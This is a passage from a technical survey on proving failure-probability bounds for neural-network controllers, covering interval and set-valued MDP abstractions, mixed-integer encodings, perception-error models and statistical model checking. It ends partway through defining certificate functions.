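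The upper limit in their paper contains $1-l_b$ where the derivation above gives $l_b$. This looks like a misprint, because the printed formula can give a limit that is too low. For example, if two scores vary independently between −2 and 0, the first action's probability can reach 0.88, but the printed formula gives a maximum of 0.05. A program that used this formula could return unsound failure bounds.

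### Interval MDPs and the robust update

In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower limit $\underline p(c')$ and an upper limit $\overline p(c')$ instead of a single probability. The adversary may choose any probabilities within these limits, provided that they add up to 1. The true probabilities at any state in the cell are one such choice, so the earlier soundness proof carries over. For a given cell and choice, the update looks for

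$$
\max_{p}\ \sum_{c'}p(c')\,V_{k-1}(c')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \underline p(c')\le p(c')\le\overline p(c'),\quad \sum_{c'}p(c')=1 .
$$

To find this maximum, the program first gives every successor its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability in descending order of failure value, raising each successor to its upper limit until the total is 1. No other distribution gives a higher result, because moving probability to a successor with a lower failure value can only reduce the result.

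The table works through an example with three successors, whose values are 1, 0.2 and 0.

| Value of the successor | Interval | Lower limit | Added | Final probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0 | [0.3, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.46 |

Assigning as much probability as the intervals allow to the successors with the lowest values first would give 0.18. The width of the intervals alone therefore leaves the result uncertain by 0.28, and this excess can accumulate from step to step, as can the excess from large cells.

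### Exact limits from mixed-integer programming

Bacci and Parker compute the limits on the scores with mixed-integer linear programming. This technique maximises a linear function under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $z$ be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and $h$ its output. With a switch $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1 and a large constant $M$, the constraints

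$$
0\le h-z\le M\delta,\qquad 0\le h\le M(1-\delta)
$$

describe the unit exactly. If $\delta=0$, the first constraint forces $h=z$ and the unit is on. If $\delta=1$, the second forces $h=0$ and the unit is off. The constant has to be larger than any value that can occur in the network, since a smaller one would exclude some real behaviour and could make the limits wrong.

If the solver could set $\delta$ to any fraction between 0 and 1, and used the tightest valid constants, the constraints would reduce to the triangle that MOSAIC uses. Requiring $\delta$ to be 0 or 1 removes this source of overapproximation, but the solver may have to search through many on-off patterns. For each region, the solver runs twice per action, once to find the highest score and once to find the lowest, so a task with three actions takes six runs per region. Most of the computing time in the experiments went into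 building the interval MDP, not solving it.

### Octagons and other shapes

The 2022 method also replaces boxes with shapes that fit the reachable states better. Suppose an object's position $x$ and speed $v$ both lie between 0 and 1, and in one step the position increases by $v$. The new states form a parallelogram of area 1. The smallest box around it, $[0,2]\times[0,1]$, has area 2 and includes states that cannot occur, such as a position of 0 with a speed of 1.

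An octagon also limits the sum and the difference of two variables. In this example, $x-v$ is the old position, so it lies between 0 and 1, and this one extra limit cuts the box down to the exact parallelogram. Template polyhedra generalise boxes and octagons. The designer chooses a set of directions in advance, and the program computes the tightest limit in each. In their experiments with general templates, Bacci and Parker sampled the state space and chose directions that follow the controller's decision boundaries.

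### Where to split a region

A randomised controller often has no sharp boundary between actions. The probability of an action may rise gradually from near 0 to near 1, so the program splits a region until the upper and lower bounds on each action's probability differ by less than a threshold $\phi$.

To decide where to cut, the program evaluates the network at 1,000 random points in the region and picks the action whose probability varies most. It then sorts the points along each direction of the template and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Let $q_i$ be the action's probability at the $i$-th of $m$ points. For a cut after point $k$, the program computes the cross-entropy

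$$
H=-\frac1m\Bigl(\sum_{i\le k}\log q_i+\sum_{i>k}\log(1-q_i)\Bigr)
$$

and chooses the direction and the cut with the lowest value. For four points with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a cut in the middle gives 0.11, while a cut after the first point gives 0.65. A minimum width prevents the program from cutting off very thin slices.

The sampled points affect only the choice of cuts, so they cannot make the bound unsound. They also save time, because the program splits the region without calling the solver if the probabilities at the points differ by more than $\phi$. Otherwise it runs the solver to check that no larger difference exists between the points.

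### Results for randomised controllers

Bacci and Parker tested controllers with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units on three tasks. The physical systems are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the controllers.

In the bouncing-ball task, the controller decides when to hit a ball with a paddle, and failure means the ball stops bouncing within 20 steps. For initial speeds close to zero, the method proved within two minutes that failure is impossible. For a wider range of speeds, octagons again gave an upper bound of 0 on the failure probability, in 33 minutes, while boxes gave 0.63 in 30 minutes. The 0.63 was entirely due to overapproximation.

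In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the controller either accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². Failure means a collision. The initial gap is 3 to 10 m, the initial speed is 26 to 32 m/s, and the horizon is seven steps. The table gives the failure bound and the running time for two thresholds and three shapes. "Merged" means that the program replaced a new region with an earlier one that contains it, which saved time but increased overapproximation.

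| Shape | φ = 0.5, merged | φ = 0.33, merged | φ = 0.5, not merged | φ = 0.33, not merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.040 (176 min) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.031 (152 min) |
| Templates | 0.53 (34 min) | 0.47 (70 min) | 0.16 (48 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |

Changing only the analysis settings changes the bound by a factor of 20. Octagons gave the lowest bound in every column, and general templates sometimes gave much worse bounds than boxes. Bacci and Parker suspect that the general templates grouped large areas of the state space into single regions, which eventually overlapped the failure set.

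Even the lowest bound gives little information about longer drives. A car that starts 3 m behind the other at 32 m/s closes the gap at 4 m/s. Braking at 1 m/s², it needs 8 m to match the other car's speed, so it hits the other car after about 0.84 seconds whatever the controller does. The bound of 0.031 can hold for this starting state only because the seven steps end before the collision.

The pendulum was the hardest of the three because it has three actions and strongly nonlinear dynamics. For starting angles and speeds within 0.05 of zero, boxes with $\phi=0.5$ gave a bound of 0.057 over six steps in about 70 minutes. With smaller thresholds or other shapes, the program exceeded the three-hour limit. For most tasks, the reported horizon is the longest for which the program finished in time.

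### Noise with a continuous range of values

Wind and sensor noise do not come in a few discrete sizes. A common model adds a normally distributed (Gaussian) disturbance to the next state, which then has infinitely many possible values. The analysis can no longer list the outcomes, so it computes how likely the system is to land in each cell. This probability depends on where in the starting cell $c$ the system is, which again leads to an interval:

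$$
\underline p(c')=\min_{s\in c}T(c'\mid s,a),\qquad \overline p(c')=\max_{s\in c}T(c'\mid s,a),
$$

where $T(c'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing anywhere in $c'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose the state is a single number, the action leaves it unchanged, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. From the cell $[0,1]$, the probability of landing in $[1,2]$ is 2.3% if the system starts at 0 and 47.7% if it starts at 1, so the probability interval is [0.022, 0.478] after rounding outwards. If the neural controller is deterministic, the verifier supplies the action set of the starting cell. The program runs the robust update for each action in the set and keeps the highest result.

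Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the system can move from any cell to almost any other in one step, and the number of transition probability intervals grows with the square of the number of cells. A partition with 20,000 cells has 400 million pairs of cells for each action. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, identify the memory needed to store these intervals as the main bottleneck of interval MDPs.

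Mathiesen and colleagues reduce the number of probability intervals that must be stored when the noise is independent in each dimension. On a two-dimensional grid, the program stores one set of intervals for the row in which the system lands and another for the column. A grid of four by five cells then needs 9 intervals instead of 20, and the saving grows with the size of the grid. Treating each transition probability as the product of a row probability and a column probability also rules out some impossible distributions, which tightens the results. On systems with six and seven dimensions, the method proved success probabilities above 0.95 where existing tools returned only trivial bounds. Some of the test systems use a neural network as the dynamics model, but the method computes its own controllers instead of verifying trained ones.

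All of this requires a known noise distribution. If it is unknown, one can estimate the intervals from samples of the noise, as in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025). The bound then holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative.

### Why separate intervals lose precision

In the one-dimensional example, the probability of landing in $[-1,0]$ is also at most 47.7%, but it reaches this value only if the system starts at 0. No single starting point gives both neighbouring cells their highest probability. An interval MDP does not record this, so the adversary can combine bounds that are reached from different states.

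*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) illustrates the problem with noise divided into five pieces, each with probability 1/5. From a given cell, piece 1 leads to landing cell 1 or 2, piece 2 to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to piece 5, which leads to cell 5 or 6. The program sets the lower limit of each landing cell's probability interval to the total probability of the pieces that can lead only to that cell, and the upper limit to the total for all pieces that can lead there. Here, every lower limit is 0, and the upper limits are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the rest. The adversary may therefore put 1/5 on cell 1 and 2/5 on each of cells 2 and 3, which leaves nothing for cells 5 and 6, although piece 5 always leads to one of them.

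To see the effect on a failure bound, suppose the six cells have the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The intervals allow

$$
\tfrac15\cdot 1+\tfrac25\cdot 0.8+\tfrac25\cdot 0.6=0.76 .
$$

Gracia and Lahijanian instead use a set-valued MDP, which keeps the probability of each piece fixed. The adversary chooses only where each piece lands within its own set of cells. The worst choice is the lower-numbered cell every time, which gives

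$$
\tfrac15\,(1+0.8+0.6+0.4+0.2)=0.60 .
$$

This has the same form as the update that Katz and colleagues used for the aircraft, with pieces of noise in place of the nine combinations of accelerations. For unbounded noise, one last piece covers all noise beyond a chosen distance. Cutting off two-dimensional Gaussian noise at four standard deviations in each dimension gives this piece a probability of about 0.013%. Even if noise in this piece always led to failure, it would add at most that much to the bound in each step.

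### Finer cells can make an interval bound worse

Splitting a cell never raises the bound in the set-valued update, but it can with interval MDPs. The same example shows why. Suppose cells 1 and 2 initially form one large landing cell, 3 and 4 another, and 5 and 6 a third. Each large cell takes the higher of its two values, which gives 1, 0.6 and 0.2.

Pieces 1, 3 and 5 now each lead to a single large cell, so all three lower limits are 1/5. The upper limits are 2/5, 3/5 and 2/5. The robust update assigns probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which gives 0.68.

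| Landing cells | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Three large cells | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Six small cells | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Splitting the cells raises the interval bound because it removes the information that piece 5 must land in one of the last two cells. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) proves that the upper and lower bounds from set-valued MDPs converge to the true probability as the pieces of noise and the cells become smaller. The proof assumes a finite horizon, bounded noise with a bounded density, and dynamics that do not change too abruptly. Interval MDPs built from landing regions have no such guarantee.

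The theorem covers controllers that the method computes itself, which assign one action to each cell. A trained network does not have this form because its decision boundaries cut through cells. However, if the noise spreads the next state smoothly, the probability of landing in a cell that a boundary crosses shrinks as the cells get smaller. The theorem may therefore extend to networks, but this would need a separate proof.

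### Measurements of the tighter models

The 2025 paper compares the models on several systems with Gaussian noise. The experiment closest to verifying a trained controller is about heating a building with two to four rooms. The controller is a fixed lookup table, and the temperatures must stay within a safe range for 15 steps. The results table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of remaining safe.

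| Rooms | Cells | Pieces of noise | Gap, interval MDP | Gap, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 17 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 65 | 0.066 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

The advantage of the set-valued model grows with the number of rooms. In the four-room building, it reduced the average bound on the probability of failure from 14.3% to 2.5% across 100 randomly chosen starting cells. In 1,000 simulations from each of these cells, the share of safe runs rounded to 100%. The set-valued model took about 7.4 minutes instead of 1.9 and used 0.54 GB of memory instead of 0.20.

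Gracia and Lahijanian also tested a multi-interval MDP, which keeps the intervals but adds limits on the total probability of groups of cells. In the four-room building, it reduced the gap only to 0.102 and took about two and a half hours, because every update requires solving a linear program. They prove that a set-valued MDP is always at least as tight as either interval model when built from the same cells and pieces of noise.

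The set-valued bound is useful only if the pieces of noise are small. For a vehicle with three state variables, the average gap was 0.558 with 27,001 cells and 37 pieces, and fell to 0.260 with 101 pieces. The theorem also compares the set-valued model only with intervals formed from the same pieces. For Gaussian noise, a program can often compute much sharper intervals directly from the formula for the distribution, and these could give the better bound if the pieces are coarse.

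### Trained networks under continuous noise

None of the experiments in *Beyond Interval MDPs* uses a neural controller. The vehicle controllers come from the abstraction, and the heating controller is a table. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes two studies by Sun and colleagues that verify networks with a discrete abstraction. In 2019, they analysed a network that steers a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions using a laser range sensor, and in 2022 they extended a similar approach to random dynamics. Both studies rely on simple dynamics, which are linear in the 2019 work.

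The survey objects to such methods on two grounds. It is usually unrealistic to assume that a discrete model represents the environment faithfully, and the number of abstract states can grow explosively. The first objection is weaker for the models described here, because their cells and intervals contain the behaviour of the continuous dynamics model by construction, although that dynamics model may not fit the real world. The second objection applies in full, since a partition that captures both the network's decision boundaries and the noise needs many cells.

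Combining a trained network with the set-valued update would not require new mathematics, because the verifier provides the action sets and the pieces of noise provide the landing regions. The difficulty is computation time, since the aircraft model, the largest system with a trained network described so far, has four inputs and 40 steps and took ten days with only nine outcomes per step. Gracia and Lahijanian used between 37 and 145 pieces for two-dimensional noise, so giving the aircraft continuous accelerations at a similar resolution would multiply the number of outcomes per step by 4 to 16.

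## Controllers that act on an estimate of the state

So far, the network has received the true state as its input. A real controller relies on sensors, so the network receives an estimate $\hat s$ and outputs $\pi(\hat s)$, while the system still moves from the true state $s$. If $s$ lies in a cell $c$ and $\hat s$ lies just outside it, the controller may take an action that it would not take for any input in $c$. The action set for $c$ covers only inputs in $c$, so it may omit this action, and the failure bound may then be too low.

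### Enlarging the cell by the error

The repair is simple if every component of the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Let $c^{+\varepsilon}$ be the cell enlarged by $\varepsilon$ on every side. The verifier examines this larger box, and the action set has to satisfy

$$
\{\pi(\hat s) : \hat s\in c^{+\varepsilon}\}\subseteq A_c .
$$

The analysis still computes the landing cells from $c$ itself, because the error changes the controller's command but not the system's position. The earlier soundness proof applies unchanged, since $A_c$ again contains the action the controller takes.

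In the slippery world, a larger estimation error can raise the failure bound. The agent starts in the box $[3.2,3.6]\times[4.2,4.6]$ beside the pit, and its two-step failure bound is 0.17 if it knows its position exactly. Suppose the controller chooses "up" when the estimated height is below 6 and "right" otherwise. After a first move up, the true height is between 5.2 and 5.6. With an error of at most 0.3, the estimate stays below 6 and the bound remains 0.17. With an error of up to 0.5, the estimate can reach 6.1, so the action set becomes {up, right} and the bound rises to 0.59, as it did earlier when the cell was too large.

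This time, splitting cells doesn't remove the increase. At a true height of 5.6, a sensor that reads 0.5 too high does make the controller steer into the pit. Every decision boundary has a band around it, $2\varepsilon$ wide, in which both actions remain possible however small the cells are. The bound is still pessimistic if large errors are rare, because the adversary chooses the error at every step.

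*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the same idea without probabilities. In one test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a network's estimates of its heading and its distance from the centre line. The limits on the estimation errors come from test images. With limits that cover 99.68% of the observed errors, the analysis shows that the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centre line for 20 seconds, but with limits that cover 99.7%, the same controller is no longer safe. The worst-case guarantee holds only for errors within the limits, and a few of the test errors exceeded them.

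### Error rates learned from images

When the state is estimated from camera images, the error usually has no useful limit. Glare or an unfamiliar object can make the estimate almost arbitrarily wrong, and allowing for every such case would enlarge each cell to cover most of the state space. The alternative is to measure how often the network errs and treat those rates as probabilities.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They compared the network's estimates with the true values on 11,108 images and recorded the results in a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each estimate for each true value. The table shows the resulting rates for the heading.

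| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 7,035 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 | 1,972 |

Each row serves as a probability distribution for the estimate. The model no longer includes the camera or the network, and the small Markov chain that remains can be analysed by PRISM over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

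The calculation is exact for this chain, but the chain may not contain the real system's behaviour. The chain treats measured rates as true probabilities. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one, so the chain gives this error a probability of zero. However, an error with a true rate of 0.14% would be absent from a sample of 2,101 images about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final result, but left out transitions that never occurred in the data and could not compute the intervals for more than four steps within two hours. The chain also uses one set of rates for a whole range of headings, although the rates may vary within that range.

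### Intervals that hold throughout a cell

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address both the limited data and the variation within a cell. Their perception network only reports whether it detects an obstacle. They divide the possible distances to the obstacle into bins and count the detections in each.

They then replace each measured rate with a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which contains the true rate with at least the stated probability. For example, if the network detects the obstacle in all 100 images of a bin, the 95% interval runs from $0.025^{1/100}=0.964$ to 1. The probability that at least one interval misses its true rate can be as high as the sum of the probabilities for the individual bins. For an overall confidence of $1-\alpha$ with $m$ bins, each interval therefore needs a confidence of $1-\alpha/m$.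 With 20 bins and $\alpha=0.05$, the lower limit in the example falls to $0.00125^{1/100}=0.935$.

These intervals cover only the average rate in a bin. In a test with an artificial detector, the probability of detection at a distance of $x$ metres is

$$
p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.1(x-35)}} ,
$$

which gives 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. For a bin from 30 to 40 m, more data would narrow the interval around roughly 50%, which is wrong at both ends of the bin.

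To correct for this, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which has the same S-shaped form as $p(x)$, to all the data. They then widen each interval on both sides by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin. Here the difference is 0.24. With bins 1 m wide, it would be at most 0.025, but each bin would contain about a tenth as many images, so the confidence interval would be wider before this correction.

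The widened intervals become the transition probabilities of an interval MDP, which the robust update can solve. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with confidence $1-\alpha$, the true probability of remaining safe lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in this model. The confidence level reflects the uncertainty from estimating the intervals from sampled images. If the intervals are correct, the safety bound provably holds. The theorem also assumes that the true detection rate varies within a bin by no more than the correction allows. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their experiments, but do not prove it.

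They tested the method on automatic emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the stationary obstacle. The detector was YOLO11, an object-recognition network. A fixed rule chose between no braking, light braking and full braking based on speed and distance, but the car didn't brake when the network failed to detect the obstacle. To estimate the detection rates, they recorded 181,000 images during 500 approaches at 6 m/s.

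They then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s. The car crashed 330 times, so the true probability of a collision is between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. This braking system is unsafe, but they ran it to check whether the computed intervals contain the measured result. The table shows how four ways of modelling the detector performed.

| Model of the detector | Bin widths for which the result was valid |
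|---|---|
| Measured rates without confidence intervals | None |
| Confidence intervals without the correction | Small ones only |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve itself | All but small ones |
| Confidence intervals with the correction | All |

The first row uses the approach of an earlier confusion-matrix model, and its failure shows that treating measured rates as exact can give a wrong verdict in practice. The third row shows that the logistic curve does not describe YOLO11 well enough to be used directly. This is a concern for the full method because the correction in the last row comes from the same curve. The correction was large enough here, but it might be too small for a detector whose rate changes more sharply within a bin.

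*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses probability intervals for perception errors in a shield, a program that blocks risky actions while the system runs.

### A guarantee with two probabilities

The braking controller is a simple rule that receives a yes-or-no answer. If the controller is a neural network that receives a numerical estimate, the analysis has to follow the true state and the estimate separately. Let $p(\hat c)$ be the probability that the estimate falls in cell $\hat c$ when the true state is in cell $c$. Outside the failure set, the worst-case update becomes

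$$
V_k(c)=\max_{p}\sum_{\hat c}p(\hat c)\max_{a\in A_{\hat c}}\sum_i p_i(a)\max_{c'\in L_i(c,a)}V_{k-1}(c') ,
$$

where $p$ ranges over all distributions within the learned intervals. The action set belongs to the cell of the estimate, and the landing cells belong to the cell of the true state.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build an interval MDP from such pairs of cells. They state the result in nested form:

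$$
\Pr_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\,\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{failure})\le\beta\,\Bigr]\ge 1-\alpha .
$$

The inner probability concerns a single run of the system, and model checking bounds it by $\beta$. The outer probability concerns the images used to build the model, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.001$, up to one in twenty such guarantees may be false, and a false one can understate the risk by any amount. A very small $\beta$ therefore has limited value unless $\alpha$ is also small.

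Their main test is the mountain car, the hill-climbing problem that Julian and Kochenderfer also used. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another uses this estimate and the true velocity to choose the throttle. The model has 1,008 cells and about 23,000 transitions, with 100 images from each cell. Starting from either position 0.2 and velocity 0.07 or position 0.3 and velocity 0.06, the car reaches the goal at 0.45 within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991, so $\beta=0.0009$.

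Under the standard equations of the task, the car reaches the goal from these two starting states within four and three steps, respectively, even at full reverse throttle. The controller and its vision therefore make no difference, so the bound is not evidence that they are safe. A second test, in which a simulated agent has to reach a waypoint, is more informative about how tight the bounds are. The proved probability of success from the usual start was 0.69 with $\alpha=0.05$, although every simulated run in the unchanged environment succeeded.

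The theorem assumes that the interval MDP contains the real system with confidence $1-\alpha$, but the published algorithm does not fully ensure this. It evaluates the controller only at the corners of each cell instead of using a verifier, so it can miss actions the controller takes elsewhere in the cell. It adjusts the confidence level for the number of possible estimates but not for the number of cells, so $1-\alpha$ applies to each cell separately. It also does not correct for variation within a cell, as the method of Cleaveland and colleagues does.

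### Checking the model in a new environment

The learned rates apply to the environment in which the images were taken. To check whether they hold elsewhere, Peper and colleagues collect new images with known true states and use Bayesian statistics. For each cell, they first treat all possible error rates as equally likely and then update this belief with the new counts. From the result, they calculate the probability that the new rates lie within the old intervals.

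Suppose the old model gives a detection rate between 0.80 and 0.95. If the network detects the obstacle in 90 of 100 new images, the probability that the new rate lies in this interval is 98%. With 9 detections in 10 images, the probability is 58%, because a result from so few images is compatible with many different rates. With 50 detections in 100 images, it is almost zero.

In the waypoint task, a constant error added to the agent's estimates simulates a new environment. The table compares the results in this environment with those for new data from the original environment.

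| Environment | Successful runs | Probability that the model still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four data sets | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted, ten environments | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0.00 |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model. The experiment therefore does not show whether the check would detect a small change that raises the risk slightly, which would be harder to notice in practice.

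The reported probabilities are also medians over all cells, so half of the cells may have lower values. The guarantee for a new environment requires the rates in all cells to lie within their intervals at once, and the probability of this cannot exceed the lowest probability for any single cell. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with few images get very low values. The median is a reasonable signal that the environment has changed, but it cannot serve as the confidence level in the nested guarantee.

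### Verifying the controller on generated images

Another way to handle a camera is to use an image generator, as in the earlier runway example. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained the generator on 10,000 simulated views of a runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, plus two latent variables. These represent differences between images taken from the same position and heading, such as which part of the dashed centre line is visible.

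With the generator attached, the controller has four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the range of steering angles in each cell for all values of the latent variables. They then used a set-based analysis to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

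The proof covers every image that the generator can produce, but real images may differ. To measure this gap, the study calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This test can reveal parts of the training data that the generator fails to cover, but it cannot detect real conditions that are missing from the training data. The training images came from a 200 m stretch of one runway, and the study left other weather and times of day to future work.

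The problem had to be simplified further to make it small enough for the verifier. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the analysis used grey images of 8 × 16 pixels, whereas the original images were in colour and had 200 × 360 pixels. A smaller network also replaced the original generator. Katz, Corso and colleagues restricted the latent variables to 80% of their range because the generator often produced flawed images at the edges of the full range.

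The analysis gives a yes-or-no verdict because it allows the latent variables to take any value at every step. Computing a failure probability would require a distribution over these values that matches how often the corresponding images occur in reality.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The probabilistic models above draw a new estimate at each step, independently of the earlier ones. But if low sun causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads right leaves the taxiway after three steps without a correction. TaxiNet misclassifies this heading as "straight" with probability 0.377. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is $0.377^3=5.4\%$. If the cause of the error lasts for all three frames, the probability is 37.7%. Both cases produce the same confusion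 matrix, so the matrix cannot distinguish them.

Confidence intervals do not solve this problem, because the adversary can choose the highest error rate in the interval at every step but cannot make the errors occur together. Persistence also makes the intervals too narrow, because similar images carry less information than independent ones. The 181,000 images in the braking study came from only 500 approaches, with about nine images per approach in each 5 m bin. If the detector always gave the same answer for all nine, the confidence intervals would have to be about three times as wide.

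One remedy is to include the cause of the errors in the state, for example by learning separate error rates for each kind of lighting. These rates can differ greatly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports TaxiNet's results on images of an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight. In bright light, the network classified 964 images correctly and mistook 44 for a particular turned heading. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and made the same mistake 621 times. This remedy works only for causes that the designer has identified and collected images of.

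More generally, the failure bound remains sound if each interval contains the error rate given the full history, including earlier errors. If one error can make the next one certain, the interval has to extend to 1, and the analysis again assumes the worst error at every step.

The methods that make this assumption already cover persistent errors. With an enlarged cell, the adversary can repeat the same error any number of times, and with a generator it can keep the latent variables fixed. In one of the worst cases that Lin and colleagues found, a taxiing aircraft appears to be aligned with the centre line while it drifts off the runway. For a rover, they also ran 10,000 random simulations from each starting point, and these missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found.

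## Simulation and certificate functions as other routes to a probability bound

Two other methods bound the probability of failure without building a finite model over cells. The first simulates the closed loop many times and counts the failures. The second looks for a function of the state and proves that its value cannot rise on average. Like the MDP, both depend on the dynamics model being correct.

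### The bound from failure-free runs

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, and $n$ independent runs all end without a failure. The probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, one can reject every $p$ for which it is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$
(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n .
$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which a suspected side effect never occurred. For a controller, 1,000 failure-free runs give an upper limit of 0.003. The table shows how many failure-free runs other limits require.

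| Upper limit on the failure probability | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 135 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but every tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many. Three billion runs occupy one processor core for five weeks if each takes a millisecond, or 95 years if each takes a second. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making failures more frequent in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards, but it may miss a kind of failure that the altered simulation rarely produces.

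If some runs do fail, their share estimates $p$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to perform

$$
n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}
$$

runs, which is 18,445 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$.

These numbers don't depend on how many state variables the system has. The program only has to evaluate the network, so the network can be any size and take camera images as input. The estimate also contains no overapproximation.

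### Which starting states the bound covers

The probability $p$ applies to a run whose starting state is drawn from a distribution the tester chose. Suppose the tester draws starting states evenly from the whole state space, and the controller always fails from 0.1% of them and never from the rest. Then $p=0.001$, and 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of showing no failures. The resulting upper limit of 0.003 on $p$ is correct for a randomly drawn start, but a system that starts in one of the failing states is certain to fail. A model checker would give the cells containing those states a failure probability bound of 1.

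Starting every run from the same state avoids this averaging, but the result then covers only that state. About 50 failure-free runs would establish a probability bound of 0.0605 for a single encounter between two aircraft. Katz and colleagues needed ten days to prove the same bound, but theirs holds for every encounter in the model with 40 seconds to go.

### Deep statistical model checking

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applies simulation to a trained network inside an MDP whose choices are the controller's own actions, as in reinforcement learning. The network makes the choice in each state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain. A statistical model checker then simulates this chain until it has enough runs for the required confidence. The method treats the network as a black box but needs an executable formal model of the task (*A Review of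 Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023).

The test problem is Racetrack, in which a vehicle must drive across a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. In each step, the controller can change the vehicle's speed by one unit in each direction, and the change has a 20% chance of failing to take effect. Gros and colleagues estimated the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal from every cell of the track, starting at rest. On the smallest track, the probability of a crash was mostly below 0.1. On two others, it was above 0.5 over large areas.

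The resulting maps showed that, between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the probability of reaching the goal from one area near the start fell below 0.25. The training statistics did not show this flaw, and the average reward rose slightly over the same period.

Ordinary model checking of the same MDP, without the network, gives the best result any controller could achieve. When accelerations failed half the time, the network came close to this optimum only near the goal line. Elsewhere, a better controller could have reduced the risk.

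In later experiments, the group enlarged one track until the model had almost 150 million states. The time per starting state grew about linearly with track size, while the number of runs hardly changed. The 95% confidence level applies to each starting state separately, so up to one in twenty of the estimates on a map may be off by more than the stated 0.01. The maps can include every cell only because the grid is finite.

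### Functions that cannot rise on average

A certificate function $W$ assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. $W(s)\ge 0$ for every state $s$.
2. $W(s)\ge 1$ for every state in the failure set $B$.
3. From every state $s$ outside $B$, the expected value of $W$ after one step is at most $W(s)$.

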